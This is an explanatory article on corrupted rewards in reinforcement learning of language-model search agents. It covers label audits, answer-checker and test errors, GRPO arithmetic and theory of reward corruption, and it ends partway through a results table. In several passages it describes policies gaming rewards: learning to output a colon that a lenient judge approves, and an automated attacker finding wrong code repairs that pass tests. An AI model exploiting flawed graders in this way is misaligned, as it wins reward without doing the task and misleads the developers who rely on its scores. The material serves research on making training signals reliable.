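# Corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning of language-model agents: wrong data, wrong graders and attempts to clean the signal

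## How agents are trained by reward, and where the reward can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score for the result, called the reward, and then changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to teach their models to work through mathematical problems, repair programs and look things up. Where a task has a checkable result, a short program compares the model's answer with a stored one and issues the reward, so no person has to grade it. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

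The reward is only as reliable as the comparison with the stored answer. A model that finds the right answer scores zero if the stored one is out of date, and a model that invents an answer gets full marks if it happens to match. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argued that such errors are common in the data behind search agents, that they ruin training, and that training in a clean artificial environment fixes the problem. The argument is plausible, but any step could be false, and following one agent's training makes it easier to see where.

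### One question, from search to reward

An agent here is a language model that acts over several steps instead of answering at once. A search agent sends queries to a search engine, reads the results, and answers when it has enough information. Many later papers copy the search agent from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) or compare their results with it.

The training questions came from two public datasets. Natural Questions contains factual questions that usually take a single lookup, and HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one page. Each question has a stored reference answer, called its label. The corpus, the collection of documents available to the agent, was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model being trained, called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next action, was an open Qwen2.5 model with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

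A prompt instructs the policy to reason whenever it gets new information, to put a query between two special markers if it lacks knowledge it needs, and to put its final answer between another pair. When the closing search marker appears, the software pauses generation, runs the query, adds the three best-matching passages to the text and resumes generation. The agent can take at most four actions. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence instructing it to rethink. One complete attempt, from question to final answer, is called a rollout.

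Jin and colleagues show a rollout for a question asking for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The label is "McComb, Mississippi". The trained agent searched for the perfume, found that it was Britney Spears's, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb. It ran a third search, on McComb, that it did not strictly need, and answered correctly. A comparison model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

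The agent earns 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. Only the final answer counts, so a sensible query earns no credit by itself and a lucky guess earns full credit. Jin and colleagues chose this rule over a learned reward model, a second neural network that scores outputs, partly to save computation and partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward.

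The training algorithm then updates the policy by raising the probability of the words the model wrote in rollouts that did well and lowering it for those in rollouts that did badly. It skips the passages that the search engine supplied, since the model did not choose those words. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.431 on seven question-answering benchmarks when training skipped these passages and 0.343 when it did not. A model of the same size that received one batch of passages and no reinforcement learning averaged 0.304.

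So the agent learned a good deal from the rewards, whatever their faults. However, the benchmarks use the same matching rule as training, and two of them come from the same datasets as the training questions, so a fault shared by the training and test labels would not show up in these averages.

### Two ways to compare an answer with a label

Search-R1 uses exact match as its reward rule. The checker normalises the agent's answer and the reference answer, for instance by lower-casing them and stripping punctuation, and gives a reward of 1 only if they are then identical.

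The common alternative is token-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Let P, the precision, be the share of the answer's words that also occur in the label, and R, the recall, the share of the label's words that also occur in the answer. Then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the texts have no word in common. For the perfume question the two rules work out as follows.

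| Answer | True? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | yes | 1 | 1 |
| McComb, Mississippi, United States | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| Houston, Texas | no | 0 | 0 |

Exact match can give no reward to a correct answer because it names the country as well as the city. F1 can give the wrong city half the full reward, not much less than it gives the correct city with the country added. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise both rules for these faults and replace them with a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same.

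*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early search agents used exact match as the reward and most later ones moved to F1, then compares the two. In the Search-R1 setting, with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on F1 gave an average exact-match score of 0.391, while training on exact match gave 0.422. The exact-match agent also did better when both were scored by F1. The F1-trained agent had increasingly stopped giving answers, which the reward did not discourage because no answer and a wrong answer both earn zero. Deducting 0.1 for a rollout without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer raised the F1-trained agent's average exact-match score to 0.429. Wrong labels aren't needed to explain this failure, so a bad training run is not enough to show that the data is wrong.

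### From reward to update

A raw reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question every rollout earns it, while on a hard one it marks a rare success. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline. Search-R1 by default uses an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. A cheaper alternative comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It drops the extra network and compares rollouts with each other. The policy makes G attempts at the same question, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

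Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose that one of five attempts is right, five being the number in Search-R1's GRPO variant. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. Now suppose that the label is wrong, four attempts find the true answer, and the fifth gives a wrong answer that matches the label. The rewards are the same, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2 and each correct answer gets −0.5.

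If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no gradient, so it gives no direction in which to change the policy. *DAPO* (2025) points this out for questions the model already answers perfectly, and the same is true of questions on which every attempt scores zero. *DAPO* therefore keeps sampling questions until every group in the batch has mixed rewards. Wan and colleagues instead tried each question 256 times beforehand and kept only those of medium difficulty.

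This matters a great deal for wrong labels. Under exact match, a false label that no attempt ever reproduces yields a row of zeros. It wastes computation but pushes the policy nowhere. An error does its damage under GRPO when it separates the attempts within a group, so that some of them gain by it and others lose. F1 makes that easier, because answers that all miss a false label may still overlap with it to different degrees. (PPO has no group mean to cancel against, so a row of zeros can still produce an update there if the extra network expected more.)

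The same arithmetic can make a stricter reward train a worse model, even when the labels are right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model with three different rewards, using three random seeds for each. The rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a well-formed answer. For every seed, exact match gave the worst results over the same length of training, even when the models were scored by exact match. A weak model seldom matches a label word for word, so many groups probably received all zeros, though this may not be the whole explanation. The result also conflicts with that of Xu and colleagues, and nobody yet knows what determines whether an F1-trained agent stops answering.

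### What counts as a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalized the problem before language-model agents existed. The paper distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and it can act differently in different situations. The paper's example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The two rewards agreed on most of the course, but in the lagoon the observed reward was high and the true reward was zero.

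Reward corruption is any difference between the reward given and the reward intended. Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but corruption can also be consistent, as in the lagoon example, where the reward was too high every time.

A reward of 0 or 1 can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a correct answer that earns no reward, and a false positive is an incorrect or unsupported answer that earns one. A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define the false-negative rate as the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. They caution that what counts as correct depends on the designer's goal. A right answer reached by bad reasoning deserves its reward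 if the designer cares only about the final answer, but it is a false positive if the designer wants sound reasoning.

Errors get into a search agent's reward at several points, most obviously through the label. A label may have been wrong from the start, as in a training question Zhang and colleagues found about the monkey in *The Lion King*, which was labelled "Kwaheri" instead of "Rafiki". It may also have been correct once but gone out of date. Even carefully annotated data can contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on steps in mathematical solutions, are incorrect, and that existing algorithms still fully "TRUST" the reward signal.

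The corpus can cause problems even when the label is correct. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked 9,000 multi-step training questions against the 2018 Wikipedia copy and found that the supporting evidence was missing for 3,321 of them. A Search-R1-style agent still got 1,697 of these questions right at least once, presumably from what the model had learned in earlier training. On 831 of them every attempt succeeded, so the advantages were zero. The other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, had both correct and incorrect attempts, so they pushed the policy toward whatever the successful attempts happened to do.

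The answer checker, a rule, then compares the agent's answer with the label. It can wrongly reject "0.5" because the label is "1/2", or reward the wrong answer "Jackson" because, like the correct answer, it is in Mississippi.

Some designers use a learned reward model or a language model as judge to make the comparison. Such a grader handles paraphrase better but makes mistakes of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. This kind of mistake is worse than a wrong label because it applies to every question, so the policy can learn to produce the colon. Such errors are called exploitable. Gupta and Joshi's survey also lists another way the reward can be corrupted, which is that the policy may have access that lets it alter the verifier itself. Agents that write and run code sometimes have such access, but an agent that can only search and answer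 does not.

### A correct reward and a wrong lesson

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that do this because the unintended goal earned just as much reward in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end. It kept doing so when the two no longer coincided. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from incompetence on unfamiliar inputs, because the agent still plays well but pursues the wrong goal.

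In principle, the training rollouts show whether bad behaviour comes from a corrupt reward or from poor generalisation. The reward is corrupt if it doesn't match what the designers intended on those rollouts. If it does match, and the behaviour goes wrong only on new cases, the policy has generalised badly. Correcting labels will not help then, though more varied training tasks might.

In search agents, it is hard to distinguish a false positive from bad generalisation. The agent described earlier, which answers from memory when the evidence is missing, could be an example of either. If the designer meant to reward correct final answers, the agent earned its reward fairly, and any later guessing on questions outside its memory is bad generalisation. If the designer meant to reward answers supported by the retrieved pages, the reward was a false positive. Papers on search agents rarely specify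 which was intended.

### The argument in four links

Zhang and colleagues attribute corrupted rewards to training data that no longer match the facts. They argue that the resulting signal harms agents by "penalizing correct reasoning or rewarding hallucination". Hallucination here means a confident statement that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Their argument is a chain of four claims.

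1. The data do not match the world: labels and documents are outdated, ambiguous or false.
2. The rewards are therefore corrupted, so that agents lose reward for right answers and gain it for invented ones.
3. Training therefore becomes unstable and can end in collapse, a lasting fall in performance, often to near zero.
4. Clean feedback repairs this when the agent gets it in a curriculum, an order of tasks that runs from easy to hard.

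They base the mismatch on an automated audit of Search-R1's training questions, the instability on public logs of a Search-R1 run that collapsed, and the repair on agents they trained in a synthetic world they built. They call accurate rewards "a necessary condition" for stable training of search agents, which is a strong claim because one long, stable run on dirty data would refute it.

None of the claims implies the next. A false label may give every attempt in a group the same reward, in which case GRPO does not learn from it. If most labels are correct, corrupted rewards may only slow learning. A run may collapse for reasons unrelated to labels, as seems to have happened with the agents that stopped answering. The proposed cure changes the questions, the documents and the order of tasks together, so its success would not by itself show which change was responsible.

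## Audits of labels and answer checkers

Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that the data used to train search agents do not match the world. They had the language model Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct check the questions and labels in Search-R1's training set for four kinds of fault, and it flagged 20.64% of the items. About three in five of the flags mark questions whose answers can change over time, and many of those questions may still have given correct rewards. The share of wrong rewards may therefore be lower than a fifth, which would weaken the rest of their argument.

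### What the auditor flagged

The auditor scored each item 0 or 1 on each of four criteria. The paper gives two examples of each type, including these:

| Flag | Share of items | Question | Label | Answer the audit calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive | 12.75% | How many times has uga been sec championship? | 13 | 16 |
| Unclear | 4.71% | who is one of the following countries has won the 2017 fifa confederation cup? | Germany | none given |
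| Factual error | 2.82% | who was the 2nd longest serving chief minister in india? | Indira Gandhi | Naveen Patnaik |
| Mixed language | 0.36% | De donde es el area 722 en usa? | East central Florida | none given |

The four shares add up to exactly 20.64%. An item can fail on several criteria, so either no item failed on more than one, or the total counts some items more than once and less than 20.64% of the items have a fault.

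The first question is about how many titles the University of Georgia has won in its college sports conference. The present-day answer is 16 but the label is 13, so an agent that answers 16 gets no reward and one that answers 13 gets full reward. Whether the label is at fault depends on what the agent can read, which takes some work to determine.

The unclear question is garbled, but its label is right, since Germany did win the 2017 tournament. An agent that searches for the tournament will probably find this and earn its reward, so the garbling doesn't corrupt the reward. The paper's other unclear example, which asks when a television episode aired, is missing a verb, but its label is also right. Zhang and colleagues call such questions semantically void, which seems too strong. A better example of a harmful unclear question is in the auditor's own prompt, which includes a question about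 the producer of "Today", a title that could refer to a show or a song. An agent that chose the wrong one would earn nothing, even if it named that work's producer correctly. The prompt lists this question under time sensitivity, the largest category, so that category may also contain questions that are merely ambiguous.

The third question's label, Indira Gandhi, is false because she was India's prime minister and never a chief minister, the head of a state government. An agent that finds the right name gets zero reward, while one that guesses Gandhi gets the full reward. Zhang and colleagues describe the penalty as a negative reward, but exact-match rewards are never below zero. The correct attempt gets a negative advantage only if another attempt in its group matches the false label. This could happen occasionally with a name as famous as Gandhi's, but it seems very unlikely with "Kwaheri",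 the false label on the *Lion King* question.

The audit's corrected answer, Naveen Patnaik, also depends on the date. He passed Jyoti Basu's 23 years in office only in 2023, so a 2018 copy of Wikipedia doesn't support that answer either. Changing the label to Patnaik while keeping the same corpus would still have left the two mismatched.

The Spanish question asks where area 722 is. According to Zhang and colleagues, a correct answer in Spanish earns zero under exact match or F1. That is true of exact match, Jin and colleagues' rule, but "Florida" is the same word in both languages, so F1 gives partial credit:

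| Answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| East central Florida | 1 | 1 |
| Este central de Florida | 0 | 0.57 |
| Miami, Florida (wrong) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Centro-este de Florida | 0 | 0.33 |

For the second row, two of the answer's four words occur in the label and two of the label's three words occur in the answer, so P = 1/2, R = 2/3 and F1 = 0.57. The more natural Spanish phrase in the last row scores lower than the wrong city. Partial credit gives a Spanish attempt little protection under GRPO, because the attempt still falls below the group's mean if the others answer in English. The reward therefore favours English, but only on very few items, and not even on all of those, because the label in the paper's other mixed-language example is an actor's name, Benny Emmanuel, which is the same in Spanish.

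### Outdated compared with what?

The count of Georgia's football titles can differ between the label, the corpus, the present world and the model's parametric memory (what it recalls from training without looking anything up). Georgia won its thirteenth title in December 2017 and its fourteenth in December 2022, so 13 was the right answer throughout 2018, the year of the Wikipedia copy. The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, when the total was 14. An agent built on one of them could not have remembered the answer 16 or looked it up.

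The first two rows below show what exact-match grading rewards if the corpus has the 2018 figure. The other rows show what would happen with a later or incomplete corpus.

| Label | Corpus | World, January 2026 | Memory | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 16 | 13 | reading or recalling |
| 13 | 13 | 16 | 14 | reading only |
| 13 | 14 | 16 | 13 | recalling only |
| 13 | 14 | 16 | 14 | neither |
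| 13 | nothing | 16 | 13 | recalling only |

The reward depends on the label and the agent's answer, which can come only from the corpus or from memory, so what is true today doesn't affect any of these outcomes. In the second row, a model that answers from memory loses the reward even though its figure is more recent, which is arguably a good lesson for an agent that is supposed to read. The third row is the harmful case, because the reward favors an agent that recalls a stale fact over one that reads correctly. In the fourth row, every attempt probably scores zero, so GRPO makes no update. The last row represents the evidence that Zhao and colleagues found missing from the 2018 corpus.

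If the aim is to teach a model to search and read, the label should match the documents the model searches. Jin and colleagues give finding current information as a reason for building search agents, and by that standard 13 is wrong in every row. But no agent confined to a 2018 library could meet that standard, and correcting the label to 16 would make the question unanswerable.

The audit can't show how often the flagged labels are out of date. The auditor saw the question and the label but no documents, and was asked only whether the answer changes over time. Zhang and colleagues describe the flagged labels as no longer matching the current world, which is a stronger claim than the prompt supports.

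There is some reason to expect the labels and the corpus to agree. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), a study of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them, reports that annotators of such datasets gave the answer that was current at the time. Natural Questions came out in 2019, so its labels are probably close in age to the 2018 corpus. Even a gap of a few months could put some questions in the third row, though, because *SituatedQA* also found that for a large share of questions with changing answers, the previous answer had been true for about a year.

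The audit's other time-sensitive example may be one of them. The question is about India's rank by nominal GDP, and the label is "seventh". In July 2018 the World Bank's figures put India sixth, ahead of France, so a 2018 article could give either rank. As Zhang and colleagues point out, when a question has no date and the pages report several years, the agent has to guess which year the label comes from.

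### How many labels are out of date?

The audit's appendix reports no human check of the flags, so the auditor's error rate is unknown. Two other groups had people check similar judgements, and their results make the 12.75% believable as the share of questions whose answers can change. Zhang and Choi had several annotators label each question, required at least two to agree, and found that the answers to roughly 16.5% of questions in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, depend on time or place. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used a smaller Qwen model to find time-sensitive questions and tested it on 150 questions that three people had also labelled. The model found all the time-sensitive questions and was right on 90% of the 150. It classified 10.19% of 7,830 Natural Questions items as time-sensitive.

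Jiang and colleagues then looked up the current answers in July 2025, which the SearchGym audit had not done. Only 24.19% of the time-sensitive labels, or about 2.5% of all items, differed from the current answers. Applying the same fraction to SearchGym's 12.75% suggests that about 3% of items would have an outdated label, although the fraction may differ for HotpotQA, which is also part of Search-R1's training set.

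Even 2.5% may be too high, because some of the apparent ageing could be retrieval error. People checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found about one in ten wrong, and a wrong retrieved answer will usually disagree with a label that is still correct.

The same data give a rough estimate of how often a policy would lose reward for giving an answer newer than the label. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answering from memory, gave the current answer and contradicted the stored one on 12.41% of the time-sensitive Natural Questions items, or about 1.3% of all items. This figure looks high as well. It would mean that the model gave the current answer to about half of the questions with outdated labels, but to only about 8% of those whose labels were still right. There is no obvious reason for a model to be more accurate about recent changes than about facts that stayed the same, so the language model that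 judged whether two answers matched was probably inconsistent.

If "outdated" means that the label is now wrong, the largest category probably shrinks to a few per cent of items, and even those labels do not necessarily conflict with the corpus. The 2.82% flagged for factual errors is closer to the share of items with bad rewards, but that category is muddled too. The prompt for it covers questions that contain a factual error or a false premise, and its example is a question about the occupation of Dennis Rodman, a basketball player, with the label "Actor". Rodman has acted in films, so the label is more incomplete than false.

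The audit could also have missed errors. The auditor had no search engine, so it could catch a false label only if it already knew the correct answer, and many HotpotQA questions are about obscure people and places. It also could not detect the missing documents that Zhao and colleagues found, which affect far more questions than any of the audit's four categories. The audit did not measure the share of Search-R1's rewards that are wrong, which could be well below 20.64% or, counting questions without evidence, above it.

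### Correct answers that rules reject

Even with a correct label, the reward is wrong if the checker fails to recognise a correct answer. Most audits of answer checkers concern mathematics, where it is easier to tell whether two expressions are equal than whether two descriptions of a place are equivalent.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each of more than 250,000 mathematical problems four times. They kept the 226,000 answers that met the format requirements but were rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Two larger language models then judged each rejected answer, and the researchers counted it as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. This gave 87,000 false negatives, or 38.5% of the rejected answers. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. Requiring both models to agree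 probably makes the count conservative, but the hand check could not measure how many false negatives the models had missed.

This figure is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The false-negative rate is a share of the correct answers. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, so the checker can have accepted at most about 774,000. The false-negative rate must then be at least 87/(87 + 774), or roughly 10%. It could be higher, since some responses had no answer in the required format and never reached the checker.

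Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured checkers' errors more directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematical datasets, had GPT-4o decide which were correct, and checked 1,000 of its decisions against people's, which closely agreed. They then ran three common rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, perhaps because such answers more often contain words and units. The rules don't match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for instance.

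The checkers also did worse on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because only strong models solve the complicated problems, whose answers can take many forms. An error rate measured before training may therefore be too low by the end, when the policy has improved. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues saw errors build up similarly over a run. They had language models re-grade every rollout while Qwen2.5-7B was training, and by the end the checker had wrongly rejected at least one answer on 46.7% of the problems. Early in the run, the checker rejected every attempt on about 50% of problems, while the re-graders did so on only 35%, so about 15% of problems had at least one correct attempt but received zero reward for all of them.

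All these figures rely on a language model to decide what is correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by starting from the reference answers and rewriting them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. If a checker rejects such a rewrite, it has made a mistake, and nobody needs to adjudicate. The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite, some of which deliberately changed the meaning, and produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers:

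| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% |

Models usually write formulas in LaTeX notation. The last two rows are the same program with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle. Still, it shows that a paper leaves out important information if it names the library it used but not the settings.

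The causes were mostly trivial. In the LaTeX setting, spacing and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a final full stop alone could get a correct answer rejected. In *TinyV*, the main cause was words in the answer or label, followed by formatting. The two results are compatible, since Xin's rewrites were mechanical and *TinyV*'s answers came from a model that could phrase them freely. Because the rewrites were mechanical, the acceptance rates in the table are also not false-negative rates for training. For example, a model that never ends an answer with a full stop would not trigger that error.

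The cascade crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent rewrites, but it never rejected one that it processed. It also produced the only systematic false positive in the audit. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade accepted 16% of them overall, but it accepted every one when the correct number was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller.

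These rates do not carry over directly to search agents, whose answers are mostly names, dates and places. But exact match is a cruder rule than any of the four. When Zhang and Choi answered 100 questions of each type themselves, they scored rather low, partly because exact match treats "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945" as different answers, and likewise "The Patriots" and "New England Patriots". An agent trained with exact match loses reward for the same reasons. It can presumably learn the preferred form where the labels are consistent, but it cannot tell from a question whether the label includes the team's city.

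### Tests that accept wrong programs

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, whereas tests of code tend to accept incorrect programs, because a finite set of tests covers only some possible errors. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements, each counting something different.

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems with tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu et al., 2023) gave it 80 times as many tests, and language models' success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong. For MBPP, a similar collection, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that the original tests accept 15.3% of a model's programs that a longer set rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong; the longer set had rejected the rest because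 of errors in its own tests.

The highest figure comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used an automated attacker to search for wrong repairs that would pass the tests. The attacker found one on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% with a single try. These figures measure how often a deliberate search succeeds, not the share of accepted repairs that are wrong. An ordinary model might seldom produce such repairs. A policy under training is somewhere in between, since it doesn't search for wrong repairs but does repeat whatever has earned a reward.

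Stricter tests can replace false positives with false negatives. When language models wrote new tests to catch incorrect repairs that earlier tests had accepted, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

### The same error rate, two different updates

Audits like these are hard to do without. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during training is in general not enough even to detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. The reward goes up whether the policy is getting better or finding more of these wrong answers, so someone has to check a sample of answers against an independent standard.

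Even an accurate error rate doesn't show how the errors will affect training, because that also depends on which attempts are marked wrong. For example, suppose a policy answers every question correctly, makes five attempts at each, and loses 20% of its rewards to false negatives. If the errors all fall on one question in five, because its label is in a form that no attempt reproduces, all attempts at any given question get the same reward. GRPO then gives every attempt zero advantage, and the policy learns nothing from the errors. If the errors instead fall on one attempt at every question, such as the one that ends with a full stop, that attempt gets an advantage of −2 and the others get +0.5, so the policy learns to leave out the full stop. That change may be harmless or even useful, but if the rejected attempts are the more complete answers, the policy learns to give less complete ones,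 which is harmful.

Real errors seem to fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement, also by Xin, in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at the same problem, though some of that correlation may only reflect how hard each problem was. Xin's audit involved no training, and the SearchGym audit did not track what the policy learned from the flagged questions during training.

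## What theory predicts when rewards are wrong

The harm from a wrong reward depends on where the error falls and whether it repeats. In theory, two corrupted situations out of a hundred can ruin an agent's performance if it is free to seek them out, while random errors in 40% of all rewards may only slow its learning. Unlike random errors, a false label repeats the same error every time its question comes up. But the policy can't seek that error out as it could a corrupted situation, because it gains reward from the error only on that question, and only if it happens to give the false answer.

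### Why two corrupted states can be enough

Everitt and colleagues add their corruption function to a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and its action determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the agent observes correctly unless the state is corrupt. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knows from the start which environment it is in.

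Everitt and colleagues first show that no agent can be sure of doing well without some assumption about the corruption. For any set of true rewards that could explain what the agent observes, replacing every reward r with 1 − r gives another set that could explain the same observations under a different corruption. The agent can't tell these two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. So any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or, say, the one for baking cakes.

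The second result is more worrying, because its assumptions make the agent's task easy. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, many states are good, and only two are corrupt. Suppose there are 100 states, with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The agent explores them all, finds the one with an observed reward of 1, and stays there. But if the true reward there is 0.01, and the true reward in the state that seemed worst is 1, the agent receives 0.01 per step when it could have received 1. With n states the regret per step is 1 − 1/n, which is close to the maximum.

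Everitt and colleagues show that treating the observed reward only as evidence about the true one doesn't necessarily help by itself. An agent that does this can end up with the same regret as one that takes the reward at face value. It learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence that could contradict a false reading.

Two changes do help. The agent can learn about a state from another source, such as a careful human evaluation that it receives in a safe place. It can also be made less greedy. If it picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a suitable threshold, its regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))², where q is the number of corrupt states and n is the total number of states. With two corrupt states in 100, this bound is about 0.26 instead of 0.99.

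In the bad case, the errors are where they mislead the agent most. This is plausible because an agent that looks for high rewards will tend to find the ones that are too high. But the agent must also be able to reach the corrupt state and stay there, and a search agent does not choose its questions. A false label corrupts the reward on one question, and the agent can't spend the rest of its training on that question. An exploitable error, such as a judge that approves an answer consisting of a single colon, is much closer to the theorem's bad case.

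### Random errors shrink the signal

Now suppose that errors are random and depend only on whether an answer is correct. Let r\* be the intended reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let FPR and FNR be the false-positive and false-negative rates. A correct answer earns 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so on average it earns 1 − FNR. An incorrect answer earns FPR on average. Gupta and Joshi combine the two cases in one formula:

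expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r\*.

The expression in brackets is Youden's index, or J, which is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a J of 0.

The first term, FPR, is the same for every attempt, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. The remaining signal is, on average, J times the signal that a perfect verifier would give. For example, if FPR is 10% and FNR is 20%, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the update still points in the right direction but is only 70% as large.

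Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The errors also change the standard deviation, which matters when comparing false positives with false negatives.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict the course of training. For a given question, they group the policy's possible answers into a few correct and incorrect types, and let p be the probability that the policy gives an incorrect one. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of incorrect ones by

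J/σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of attempts that earn a reward, rightly or wrongly, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one correct and one incorrect type of answer, p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

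- If J > 0, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns the correct answer.
- If J = 0, p has no systematic direction and only drifts with the luck of the sampling.
- If J < 0, p rises towards 1 and accuracy collapses.

When J is positive, training with noisy rewards reaches the same result as training with clean ones, and the errors affect only how long it takes. Rad and colleagues estimate that with a J of 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps. The formula also implies that a policy learns very slowly from questions it almost always gets wrong, because GRPO can only amplify answers that the policy already gives.

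This result assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of each other and depend only on whether the answer is correct. It also assumes that what the policy learns from one question does not affect the others, that updates are small, and that groups are large enough for chance to average out. Finally, it assumes there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The "fate" half of the claim depends on there being no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. Errors weaken the reward signal, so the policy stays closer to where it started, which lowers its final accuracy as well as slowing its learning. The penalty also prevents a complete collapse when J is negative. Not everyone uses the penalty, and Zhang and colleagues set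 it to zero in their own training.

### The test on code

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs. They treated the result of the full test suite as the truth and flipped it at random at chosen rates. The model made eight attempts at each of 10,239 problems and went through the set twice, with five runs per setting. Before training, it solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try.

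| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
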